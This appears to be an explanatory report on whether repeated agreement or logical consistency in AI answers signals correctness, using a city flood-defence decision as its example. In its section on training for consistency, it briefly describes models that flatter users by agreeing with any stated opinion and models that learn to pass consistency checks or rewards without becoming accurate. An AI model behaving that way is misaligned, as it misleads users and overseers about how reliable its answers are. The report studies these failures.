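Repeated answers could agree on an error because the model is especially likely to give one particular wrong answer. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation on Ding's data in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*. For each question, they used some of a model's runs to estimate how often it gave the right answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent answers with those frequencies and compared their agreement with that in a held-out run, using only cases where the majority was wrong.

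Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time. Fifty independent attempts will produce about 35 votes for the wrong answer. Simulations of such independent attempts reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers on GPQA and 59% to 78% on AIME. The rest may come from differences between the participants' prompts, since on AIME, simulations that let a model's preferences vary between runs reproduced all of the agreement and more. With five other models and one fixed prompt, the simple simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both question sets.

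An attractive wrong answer explains most of the pattern, but why it attracts the model is still unknown. The cause could be a common misconception in the training data or the layout of the question. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 science questions, gpt-4.1-mini's majority answer kept the same content on only 35% of them, and gpt-4.1's on 56%. Part of the models' agreement apparently came from the position of an option. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova emphasise errors that remain after reordering, but they looked at answers that had already stayed the same, so the findings are compatible.

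Mehta blames an early wrong step. If an agent begins with a bad search, everything it reads afterwards may lead it further astray. This can explain why one run fails, but for ten separate runs to fail in the same way, something, such as an attractive wrong answer or search, must lead them all to take the same bad step.

Whether agreement can rule out an error depends on how widely the wrong answers are spread. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, worked out the condition. Let p be the chance that a model gives the right answer and β the chance that it gives its most common wrong answer. Suppose the errors are spread out enough that

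β ≤ (1 − p)/L

for some number L of at least 1. If the model's most common answer is wrong, its share is β, which can be at most 1/L. An answer with a share above 1/L must therefore be right, given enough runs to measure the share accurately. If no wrong answer ever takes more than half of the errors, L is 2, and any share above 50% is proof. If all the errors fall on one answer, L is 1, and even complete agreement proves nothing.

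The test questions were about charts, so a program could compute the correct answers from the underlying data. On charts where the majority answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model, which puts the threshold at 67% to 75% agreement. But half of these charts had a lower L and needed a higher threshold, and nobody can calculate L without knowing the correct answer.

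### What agreement is good for

The same chart experiment gives one of the best arguments for treating agreement as a sign that an answer is right. Khanbayov and Kurban drew each set of data eight times, varying features such as the plotting software, colours and fonts, and asked three small models to read every version. When a question that a model's majority answer got right was compared with one it got wrong, the question it got right had higher agreement 86% to 91% of the time (chance would give 50%). Agreement was a weaker sign of correctness when the models read a single version eight times. A majority vote across the redrawn charts was also about 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than a vote on one chart.

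These results are much better than Ding's, partly because redrawing the chart changes how the model reads the evidence. The city could similarly redraw its map in different software. That would expose a misread contour line, but every version would still show the old quay 40 centimetres too high.

A user can also rely on agreement to decide when to withhold an answer. In Mehta's study, accepting GPT-5's answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy from 80% to 88%, but left 45% of the questions unanswered. The same rule raised accuracy by 14 points for Llama 3.1 70B, 6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1 for Gemini 3 Pro. Taking a vote of three runs improved accuracy by at most 2 points for each of the four models. Agreement also detected failures better than the model's stated confidence did in the three models for which Mehta compared the two.

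Consistent answers may be right more often only because the questions are easier. When Mehta adjusted for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy weakened for three models and disappeared for Claude. Consistency is still useful to someone who doesn't know which questions are easy, because it helps identify them, but it is less useful to the city, which already knows that its question is hard.

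The case for using agreement to allocate computing power is even stronger, because nobody has to trust the answer. Ding simulated a rule that stops asking once a clear majority emerges. The rule needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50, without making more errors. A developer can use the saved computing power on questions where the answers remain split.

Rewarding a model for agreement is riskier. Khanbayov and Kurban trained one of their models on its own majority answers, with no information about which were correct. On chart types left out of the training, its agreement rose in all five attempts, while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 points. Others had reported gains from similar training on ordinary images, so the harm is not inevitable. But the training can make a model repeat its mistakes, and a user who sees only that its answers are more consistent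 would think it had improved.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova accept that filtering by consistency is useful, but want anyone who does it to disclose the errors that remain. They propose three figures for each kind of rewording: the error rate among the answers that pass (5.8% across their own data), the share of all errors that pass (60%), and the share of those passing errors that repeat one wrong answer throughout (77.7%).

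The first figure is the most useful for deciding whether to trust an answer. The second is easy to misread without the share of all answers that pass, which was 90% here, because a filter that accepted everything would let through 100% of the errors. They also recommend measuring how common consistent errors are in a small sample with known answers before using a filter in a new field. A small sample gives only a rough figure. If 12 of 200 passing answers are wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 3% to 10%.

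### Questions without an answer key

All of these studies used questions with an answer key, and the keys have faults. Ding suspects that some of the science questions have a wrong or ambiguous key. On the hardest questions in Mehta's study, about 30% of the answers counted as consistent errors were correct but written differently from the key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul". Some published rates of consistent error are therefore too high.

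The rate could be higher or lower for advice like the city's. Examiners often write tempting wrong options, which lead models to make the same mistake. Without such options, wrong answers might vary more, and agreement would be better evidence that an answer is right. But the FinQA questions had no options, and 83% of the errors were consistent. Models may also have seen exam questions during training, which could make them more consistent and more accurate on exams than on a new estuary. The AI could also consistently weigh lives against shellfish beds in a way the city would not.

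The city could test the AI on parts of its problem where the answers are already known, such as the heights of other quays or the final costs of finished barriers. If 6% of its consistent answers to those questions were wrong, the engineers would know roughly how far to trust its next estimate of a quay's height or a barrier's cost. They would still have no error rate for "build the barrier", because none of the test questions asked the AI to choose a plan.

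## How can tests find errors when the right answer is unknown?

The city has no error rate for "build the barrier", but its engineers can still catch the AI making a mistake. Suppose they tell it that the chance of a great flood is 20%, and it recommends the barrier over the dikes. They then raise the chance to 30%, change nothing else, and it recommends the dikes. The barrier prevents more damage than the dikes, so its advantage can only grow as floods become more likely. At least one of the recommendations is therefore wrong, although the engineers can't tell which. This kind of test, called a consistency check, looks for answers to related questions that cannot all be right.

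To run the test, the engineers need to know only that the barrier prevents more damage than the dikes, not how much more. The test is therefore valid even if the map is wrong: if the quay is low and the barrier prevents 70% of the damage, that is still more than the dikes' 60%. But the test won't reveal the map's error, because it checks only whether the AI switches in the right direction. With the costs used earlier, an AI that trusts the map will pass even though it switches from the dikes to the barrier once the chance of a flood exceeds 15%, when it should wait until the chance exceeds 60%.

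### Metamorphic testing

Software testers have used this idea for decades. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) observed that testers usually did nothing further with tests a program had passed, and proposed using them to generate new tests. Suppose a program finds a number's position in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, and correctly reports that 25 is sixth. The tester still assumes that the program has a bug, and searches for the neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40. In one of the paper's examples, the program skips an entry whenever it moves to the right-hand part of the list, so it finds 25 by chance but reports that 18 and 40 are missing.

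The right answers in that list are obvious, but the method is more valuable when nobody can see the right answer, as with a program that finds the shortest route between two places on a large map. If every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, so the tester can swap the two ends and compare the results. The tester can also pick a place on the recommended route and ask for the shortest distance to it from each end. Those two distances must add up to the length of the whole route.

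Each test catches different bugs. A program that adds a kilometre to every distance passes the first test but fails the second, because the two halves then add up to a kilometre more than the whole. A program that doubles every distance passes both tests.

Fluri and colleagues gave the idea a general form for AI models in 2023. Let x₁, …, xₙ be questions and y₁, …, yₙ their true answers, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule consists of a relation P between questions and a relation Q between answers, such that

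if P(x₁, …, xₙ) holds, then Q(y₁, …, yₙ) holds.

The tester picks questions that satisfy P, collects the AI's answers, and checks whether they satisfy Q. If the answers don't satisfy Q, at least one of them is wrong. Rewording is the simplest case, where P is "these questions mean the same thing" and Q is "these answers are equal".

A violation proves an error only if the rule is right, and some plausible rules for advice are open to dispute. Suppose the engineers remove the buyout from the list of plans and the AI switches from the barrier to the dikes. An adviser that maximises expected value would switch only if the two plans tied, but one that minimises the largest regret might switch even without a tie. The city has to decide how to compare plans before it can count the switch as a mistake. Converting every cost from euros to dollars is a safer test, because it shouldn't change the recommendation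 under either way of choosing.

### Chess, forecasts and bail

Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any person. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They changed positions in ways that should leave the rating almost the same and recorded how far it moved.

| Change | Positions | Moved by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
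|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's own recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap White's and Black's positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare, but some were extreme. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move. After Black made that move, Leela estimated the chance at 0%. An amateur who could never have found the error by studying the position could see from those two numbers that something was wrong.

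Random sampling is a slow way to find such cases. The researchers also searched for worse ones with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest contradictions. At the strongest setting they tried this on, the share of rotated boards whose rating moved by more than 0.75 rose from 0.01% to 0.09%, though the directed search found fewer of the small discrepancies. So a random test that finds nothing may have missed large errors that a directed search would find. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced failures only by a factor of between 3 and 6.6.

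The second subject was forecasting with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, both now long out of date. One check used Bayes' rule, which requires that

P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A),

because both sides are the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 broke this rule strongly in 58.8% of the 51 sets of questions. It strongly broke the rule that an event and its negation must add up to 100% in only 10.9% of cases. The researchers suggest that more complex checks may keep finding failures as models improve.

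That may be true, but the two percentages aren't comparable because the tests defined a strong violation differently. For negation, it meant that the probabilities of a statement and its negation added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. For Bayes' rule, the researchers took the square root of the gap between the two sides of the equation before comparing it with 0.2, so a gap of just over 4 percentage points was enough. If the two sides are 15% and 20%, the gap is 0.05 and its square root is about 0.22, which counts as a strong violation.

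The third subject was legal decisions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects based on their records, then altered the records to make them better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Hardly anyone thinks an additional felony should help a suspect get bail, even if people disagree about who should get it. The city could use the same approach for its own value judgments. It may not know how many shellfish beds a lower flood risk is worth, but evidence that the barrier would harm more beds than expected should never make the AI favor it more.

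The bail results were better than the forecasting results, probably because each record contained only a few facts and the model could apply a simple rule to them. But a bad rule can also do well on this test, since an AI that denied bail to everybody would have had no violations.

The researchers also tested another legal model, which predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation, by rewording one fact per case. The prediction rarely changed when they chose the fact at random, but half of the "no violation" predictions flipped when they chose the fact the model weighted most heavily. As in chess, targeted tests found many more inconsistencies than random ones.

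### Measuring inconsistency in money

The mismatch between the negation and Bayes scores is one reason for using a common unit. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured every contradiction by how much money a trader could make from it without knowing what will happen.

Suppose the AI gives a 50% chance that water will come over the city's quay within thirty years and, asked separately, a 60% chance that it won't. Treat these forecasts as the prices of two bets. A trader may move either price, and the payment depends on the outcome. Someone who moves a price from f to p receives

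- ln(p/f) dollars if the event happens;
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) dollars if it doesn't.

A negative amount is a loss. The trader knows nothing about the quay but does know that the two probabilities must add up to 1. So the trader moves the first price from f to p and the second from g to 1 − p. Adding up the payments on both bets gives

- ln(p/f) + ln(p/(1 − g)) if the water comes over;
- ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) + ln((1 − p)/g) if it doesn't.

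Raising p increases the first total and reduces the second. The smaller of the two is therefore as large as possible when they are equal, which requires

p² / (f(1 − g)) = (1 − p)² / ((1 − f)g).

Write u for √(f(1 − g)) and v for √((1 − f)g). The solution is p = u/(u + v), and putting it back into either total gives the guaranteed profit:

−2 ln(u + v).

With f = 0.5 and g = 0.6, u is about 0.447 and v about 0.548. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55% and makes −2 ln(0.995), or about 0.01 dollars, whatever happens to the water. If the forecasts had added up to 1, u + v would also have been 1 and the profit would have been zero.

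Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed when the profit is 0.01 or more. Small slips hardly matter, since forecasts of 50% for an event and 51% for its opposite yield a profit of only 0.0001. Forecasts of 89% and 1% fall ten points short of 100% and yield a profit of 0.057, which is more than the same gap would yield near 50%. The larger penalty near certainty seems right, because the difference between a 1% and an 11% chance of a flood would matter a great deal to the city.

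The researchers also used a second measure, based on how far the forecasts stray beyond what random sampling would explain. By the arbitrage measure, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of 2024, failed the negation check on more than half of the question pairs.

### Are consistent forecasters more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues asked whether these scores could predict accuracy before anyone knew the outcomes. They tested forecasters built from eight models on questions that had since been resolved, some from prediction markets and some they generated from news articles. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

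The table lists their ten checks, where P, Q and R are the probabilities of three events. A positive correlation means forecasters with larger violations also had larger errors. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | What must hold | Correlation, market questions | Correlation, news questions | Passes with 50% everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
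| Negation | P + (not P) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same forecast | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is at most Q | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And-or | P + Q = (P or Q) + (P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | (P and Q) is at most P and at most Q, and at least P + Q − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | (P or Q) is at least P and at least Q, and at most P + Q | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
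| But | (P or Q) = P + (Q but not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
| Conditional | P × (Q given P) = (P and Q) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | P × (Q given P) × (R given P and Q) = (P and Q and R) | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P = (P given Q) × Q + (P given not Q) × (1 − Q) | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions, but the negation check did not. On the news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more about an event and its negation tended to be slightly more accurate. Anyone choosing an adviser by a single consistency check could therefore be badly misled by picking the wrong check.

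Better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate, as Paleka and colleagues acknowledge, so the correlations don't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. For comparison, they found that the models' error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, correlated with forecasting error at 0.55 and 0.38 on the two sets of questions. Combining all ten arbitrage scores gave 0.62 and 0.49, only a little better. The conditional checks did much better than the exam, but with so few forecasters, the best of ten correlations will look good partly by luck. The same two checks did well on both sets, which reduces this concern somewhat.

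Ten checks also leave many possible contradictions untested. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that a set of probabilities agrees with some complete probability distribution if and only if no trader can guarantee a profit by betting against it. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes using this theorem to test models for every possible contradiction at once. The tester lists the events, works out which combinations of them can occur, and has a computer search for the most profitable set of bets. If no set of bets guarantees a profit, no further check of those forecasts can find a contradiction.

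Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran this test on 15 recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They showed each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked 14 related questions about the next day, each in a separate session. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise, and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%, so a trader could buy the two separate bets, sell the combined one, and keep the difference of 3.34 cents on three one-dollar bets, or about 1.1 cents per dollar staked.

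Andrews and Sarkar ranked the 15 models by coherence and by Brier score, and found a rank correlation of 0.91. The models differed much more in coherence than in accuracy. A trader's guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents to 20 cents per dollar staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216.

These results come from only one kind of question, about stock returns. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes during training, and a model that had memorised them would be both coherent and accurate, which could inflate the correlation. A correlation across models can help the city choose a model, but the engineers can't use it to check whether that model is right about their quay.

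The study also shows that consistency checks can find errors that repetition misses. The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Yet on 48 of the 100 stock-days in the study, its answers contradicted each other enough for a trader to lock in a profit of at least 0.1 cents per dollar. Averaging the five answers to each question barely helped, because the model was repeating its contradictions.

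Andrews and Sarkar added remarks to their questions for GPT-OSS-120B that should have been irrelevant, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Some of these remarks increased incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came when the user expressed optimism about the stock, or admitted knowing little about forecasting but guessed 70%. The contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers asked all 14 questions together. The city should therefore ask its related questions in separate sessions. If it asks them together, the AI can make its answers agree, and the engineers will learn little about how it answers a question asked alone.

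### Checking choices

The city wants a recommendation, and a forecaster with coherent probabilities might still make contradictory recommendations. Andrews describes a similar test for choices. Suppose the AI has to divide €100 million between dikes and pumps, and the prices change between two sessions.

| | Price of 1 km of dike | Price of a pump | AI's choice | Cost of the other session's choice |
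|---|---|---|---|---|
| First session | €10 million | €5 million | 8 km and 4 pumps | €80 million |
| Second session | €5 million | €10 million | 4 km and 8 pumps | €80 million |

In the first session, the AI could have bought the combination it chose in the second session and had €20 million left for more dike or pumps. It chose 8 kilometres of dike and 4 pumps instead, which implied that this combination was better. Its choice in the second session implied the opposite. If more dike and more pumps are always better, no fixed set of goals can explain both choices.

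The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a set of choices contains no contradictions of this kind, including longer chains of them, then some consistent set of goals explains all the choices, so there is no other kind to look for. Afriat also proposed a score for how serious the contradictions are. It is 1 if there are none and 0.8 in this example, because the contradiction disappears once we ignore alternatives that cost 80% or more of the budget. According to Andrews, GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 when Chen, Liu, Shan and Zhong tested it in 2023, better than people did in comparable experiments. Those tests involved only two goods and few budgets, so contradictions had little chance to appear.

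Even a perfect score would show only that the AI acts as if it had consistent goals. Those goals could still be bad ones, such as spending as much as possible on pumps.

### Passing without being right

The same weakness affects forecasts. As the table of checks shows, a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten. It fails both conditional checks, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25 and it answers 0.5. This may partly explain why those checks predicted accuracy best, since a model can't pass them by always answering near 50%.

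Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it consistent. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, asks a model several related questions, calculates the prices that the trader would set, and uses the new price for the original question as its answer. They applied it to the small model gpt-4o-mini with three of the ten checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably become more consistent on the other checks or more accurate.

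The trader's profit corresponds to a guaranteed gain in accuracy, but only on the two questions combined. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Replacing forecasts of 50% and 60% with 45% and 55% raises the combined score by about 0.01, whatever happens, but the score on one of the questions can still fall. If the water does come over the quay, 45% was a worse forecast than 50%, and the gain on the second question doesn't help someone who asked only the first. The guaranteed gain is also tiny compared with the error that remains if the true chance was 90%.

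Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar with prompts. When they told GPT-4 to write the opposite question and answer both together, strong failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%. But failures on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and on Bayes' rule from 58.8% to 68.6%. The last increase is only five more sets of questions, so it could be chance, but there was no sign of a general improvement.

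Paleka and colleagues reply that they expect a wide variety of checks to be difficult to pass without a consistent picture of the world, so a tester could draw different checks at random for each question. They also suggest having a second AI look for checks that the first is likely to fail. Andrews makes a similar suggestion for tests of choices. The chess results support searching for likely failures, since directed search found large errors that random sampling mostly missed.

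These replies deal well with the forecaster that always answers 50%, which would fail as soon as someone asked it a conditional question, but not with one that is certain of a single false story. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster that is sure every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Its probabilities are all 0 or 1 and are consistent with each other, so by de Finetti's theorem no trader can be sure of a profit against it. An AI that was certain the barrier would hold in every storm could pass in the same way, even against a cleverer opponent, because there would be no contradictions to find.

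### Training a model to be consistent

If accurate forecasters tend to be consistent, training a model for accuracy should also make it more consistent. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 52,000 questions drawn from news stories, with rewards based on what had happened. Its forecasts of later events became more accurate. The researchers then ran Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, which they had not trained the model to pass, on questions about events up to 2028.

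The average arbitrage violation fell by 15% and violations of the "and" check fell by 75%, but negation violations rose by 46%. (The main text reports an overall improvement of 44%, which doesn't match the detailed results.) So a model can become a better forecaster while getting worse at one of the simplest checks, which fits the weak correlation for negation on the 2024 news questions.

Training directly for consistency is riskier. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the case for it. Developers usually reward a model for each answer separately, and some faults are invisible that way. For example, a model may agree with whatever opinion the user expresses. Each reply can look reasonable alone, but the fault becomes obvious when two users with opposite opinions ask the same question and both hear that they are right. Pres and colleagues propose training on groups of related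 questions, using a reward such as

L + λC,

where L measures how good the individual answers are, C is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't, and λ sets how much consistency counts. They argue that judging whether two answers agree is often easier than writing the correct answer, so developers could do this with little or no outside information about what is true.

L is meant to stop the model from avoiding every contradiction by giving cautious answers that commit it to nothing. To address this danger, Pres and colleagues recommend combining consistency with other goals, or limiting how far the training can change the model. They also cite an experiment by Africa and Mani (2026) in which consistency training was supposed to stop models from flattering users but made some of them do it more.

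Experiments with simpler rewards have produced failures of the kind Pres and colleagues warn about. *Learning via Self-Consistency for Diffusion-based Video Reasoning* (2026) describes the problem in models that mark objects in a video. If a model is rewarded only for agreement between its attempts, it can learn to mark nothing every time. The researchers prevented this by calculating the majority answer before training and keeping it fixed as the target, but if that answer is wrong, the model learns the wrong answer.

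*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that if training rewards a model for giving whichever answer is currently most common among its own attempts, its most likely answer eventually becomes its only one. Suppose an AI starts by recommending the dikes 45% of the time, the barrier 35% and the buyout 20%. After enough training, it will recommend the dikes every time, whether or not they are the best plan.

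The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that models trained on the majority vote among their own answers can improve at first and then collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that over long training, majority votes worked as a reward only for models specialised in mathematics, and that rewarding models for being certain of their answers failed in every setting tested.

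Even so, majority votes sometimes train a model about as well as correct answers do, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. Each training step averages over many questions, so wrong votes that push the model in unrelated directions should largely cancel out, while those that push it in the same direction add up. This suggests that training on majority votes is most dangerous where a model makes the same mistake systematically, such as underestimating flood damage on every estuary.

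Training a model on a consistency check makes that check less useful as a test, because the model may learn to pass it without becoming more accurate. Neither attempt to fix failures on particular checks improved results on others, so checks not used in training should still find errors. The engineers can easily write their own. For example, they could convert the costs to dollars, raise the chance of a flood in steps from 5% to 50%, and ask about each pair of plans separately. If the AI ranks the barrier above the dikes at 20% but below them at 30%, they should ask it to estimate the damage under each plan at both probabilities. One of those estimates may contain a mistake they can find.

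## How much does AI advice vary on the same case?

The engineers can catch the AI contradicting itself, but they may also wonder how often its advice would change if they asked again, and whether human experts' advice varies any less. Several teams have tested AI in medicine, law and military planning on cases where experts disagree. Exam questions are a poor guide to this variation because examiners choose questions with agreed answers.

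### Treatment decisions

Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, wrote four short hospital cases on which doctors' practice is known to vary:

- whether to give blood to a heart patient just below the usual threshold for a transfusion;
- whether to restart a blood thinner after a bleeding ulcer;
- whether to send a patient home despite a slightly worse kidney test;
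- whether to give a short-acting substitute while a patient stops a blood thinner before a procedure.

In spring 2025, the researchers gave each case to six AI systems, five times each, using the same wording and a new session every time. Five were general-purpose models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The sixth, OpenEvidence, specialises in medicine.

The systems' most common answers differed on every case, splitting 4–2 on the transfusion, 3–3 on both the blood thinner and going home, and 5–1 against the substitute. Many systems also gave different answers when given the same case again. All five answers matched in 12 of the 24 combinations of system and case, and split three to two in six.

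Five runs are too few to tell a weak preference from a fairly strong one. A three-to-two split looks like guessing because it is the least consistent result possible with two options, but a system that would recommend the transfusion 80% of the time still splits three to two in about one test out of four.

The most consistent answers were not always the best reasoned. Gemini 2.0 Flash advised against sending the kidney patient home all five times because it misapplied the definition of acute kidney injury. OpenEvidence never changed its recommendation on any case, but in the bleeding ulcer case it was the only system that didn't mention the patient's risk of stroke.

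Landon and colleagues did not give the cases to doctors, so it is unknown whether six hospital doctors would disagree more or less than six AI systems that split 3–3.

*Inter-Model Variability of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in Treatment Recommendations* (Narayan, Mariajoseph and colleagues, 2026) examined AI advice on brain aneurysms (bulges in an artery) that have not burst. Few burst in any year and surgery has its own dangers, so specialists often prefer to watch and wait. The researchers described 67 real patients to ChatGPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, five times each. They compared the answers with the decisions of the hospital's specialist team and with UIATS, a published scoring system that recommends for or against treatment.

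Each model gave the same answer all five times for 81% to 84% of the patients. But the models disagreed with each other about whether to treat 13 of the 67 patients, and for seven of those, Claude alone advised waiting. Asking one model repeatedly would not show a patient that another model consistently gives the opposite advice.

Each model matched the specialist team's decision on whether to treat for 72% to 75% of the patients. The two human standards, the team and the scoring system, also disagreed with each other. The scoring system gave a clear answer for 40 patients and recommended treatment for 21 of them, while the team chose it for 13. The published test statistic implies that the team and the scoring system disagreed on 14 of the 40. Each model disagreed with the scoring system on only 10 or 11.

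For ten patients, all three models recommended treatment, but the team chose to wait. In each case, the team knew something the models had not been told. For example, one patient had dementia, and another had heart disease that made a procedure riskier. Asking the models again could not have supplied those facts.

### What counts as a human baseline

Experts disagree much more on some tasks than on others. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* had eight clinicians sort 30 patients into three levels of heart risk. Their agreement score was 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Five of the 11 models tested matched the reference answers at least as well as the clinicians did as a group. However, two groups can disagree equally often while one makes worse mistakes, and some models confused the lowest risk level with the highest, which no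 clinician did.

An AI can also disagree with people for the same reason that people disagree with each other. Anaesthetists grade how ill a patient is before surgery, and *Artificial Intelligence for American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status Classification* found that models differed from the clinicians' most common grade mainly on cases where the clinicians disagreed. The most likely explanation is that the descriptions of those cases were ambiguous.

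In law, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) asked people and models 25 questions about what is reasonable, and the people's answers varied far more. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) also found more disagreement among people than among models. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) found the reverse when the task was to list the legal issues in a court judgment. The overlap score was 88% between two human experts and 78% between two runs of the same model. The experts had less to disagree about because listing issues leaves less room for opinion than judging what is reasonable.

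Five runs of one model are most like one expert answering on five different days, while five different models are more like a panel. Comparing one model's runs with the spread among many people will usually make the model look too consistent, because the people have different values and experience. The city could ask five flood engineers which plan they prefer, but to judge the AI's repeatability it would also have to ask one of them five times, and that engineer would remember the earlier answers.

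### Legal tasks

One large test of how consistently AI models answer the same legal task ran each task 1,000 times on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, for about 12,000 runs in total. The settings were meant to make the answers as consistent as possible. The test's author described it in a December 2025 National Law Review article, *Same Question, Different Answers* (which shares its title with the 2026 comparison of 13 models). The original report is probably Or Cohen-Sasson's *Stochastic Justice* (2025), an article on human and AI inconsistency mentioned in a Jotwell review. The ranges below cover the four models.

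| Task | Consistency, simpler version | Consistency, complex version |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice legal knowledge | 97–100% | 97–100% |
| Applying the law to new facts | 62–92% | 17–61% |
| Finding and citing authorities | 21–75% | Below 26% |

The models were most consistent where lawyers need the least help. Two answers counted as consistent only if both the outcome and the reasoning matched, so the low figures don't mean that the models kept changing which side they favored.

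Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, looked only at which side models said should win. They put 500 hard questions from real cases to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, with the temperature at zero. According to Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, some models gave inconsistent answers on up to half of the questions.

The National Law Review article argues that human inconsistency follows patterns linked to factors such as tiredness or political views, while AI inconsistency is random. The 12,000 runs can't establish that AI inconsistency is random, because any variation will look random if nothing changes between runs. A test would have to change something, such as the wording, to find out whether it affects the advice.

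### Military crises

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models answer in their own words. They gave five models of the time a fictional crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan and asked each what the president should do. They ran 20 simulations per model and collected 20 answers in each simulation.

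To compare the texts, they used a program that scores how similar two passages are in meaning, and subtracted the result from 1. Identical texts score 0 and unrelated ones about 1. Swapping in synonyms gave an average of 0.08, rearranging sentences 0.17 and changing the meaning 0.37, so the researchers took 0.25 or more as a sign of a real difference. All five models' answers differed by more than rephrasing could explain. In one pair from GPT-4, which scored 0.73, the first answer withdrew a damaged destroyer and held back further troops. The second spent $200 million on automated defences and authorised the navy to use flares and sound cannons. (Both also recommended talks through the United Nations, so they were not opposites.)

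A later study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), covers newer models but uses multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy and varied which country the AI was advising. They gave each version to eight models five times, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and collected about 380,000 answers. When asked how far to escalate a crisis, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of cases. In 24% of cases, it chose a nuclear threat or strike on some runs and a non-nuclear option on others. When asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons, a model gave the same answer all five times in 99% of cases, and that answer was almost always against seeking them.

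Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, giving five matching answers on 72% of prompts. It also selected the use of nuclear weapons more often than any other model, though in only 1.9% of its answers. Jensen and colleagues collected no answers from human experts, so we can't tell from their results whether 43% is low for questions this hard.

### Separating chance from wording

AI advice on the same case can vary because the model picks its words partly by chance, because it is sensitive to how the question is worded, or both. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that AI models recommend, also counts differences between models and changes over time as sources of variation. It notes that an audit with a single prompt cannot measure the effect of wording.

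For the city, let pⱼ be the chance that wording j leads the AI to recommend the barrier, and p the average of pⱼ over all wordings. Count a recommendation of the barrier as 1 and anything else as 0. The variance of a single answer is then

p(1 − p) = average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) + average of (pⱼ − p)².

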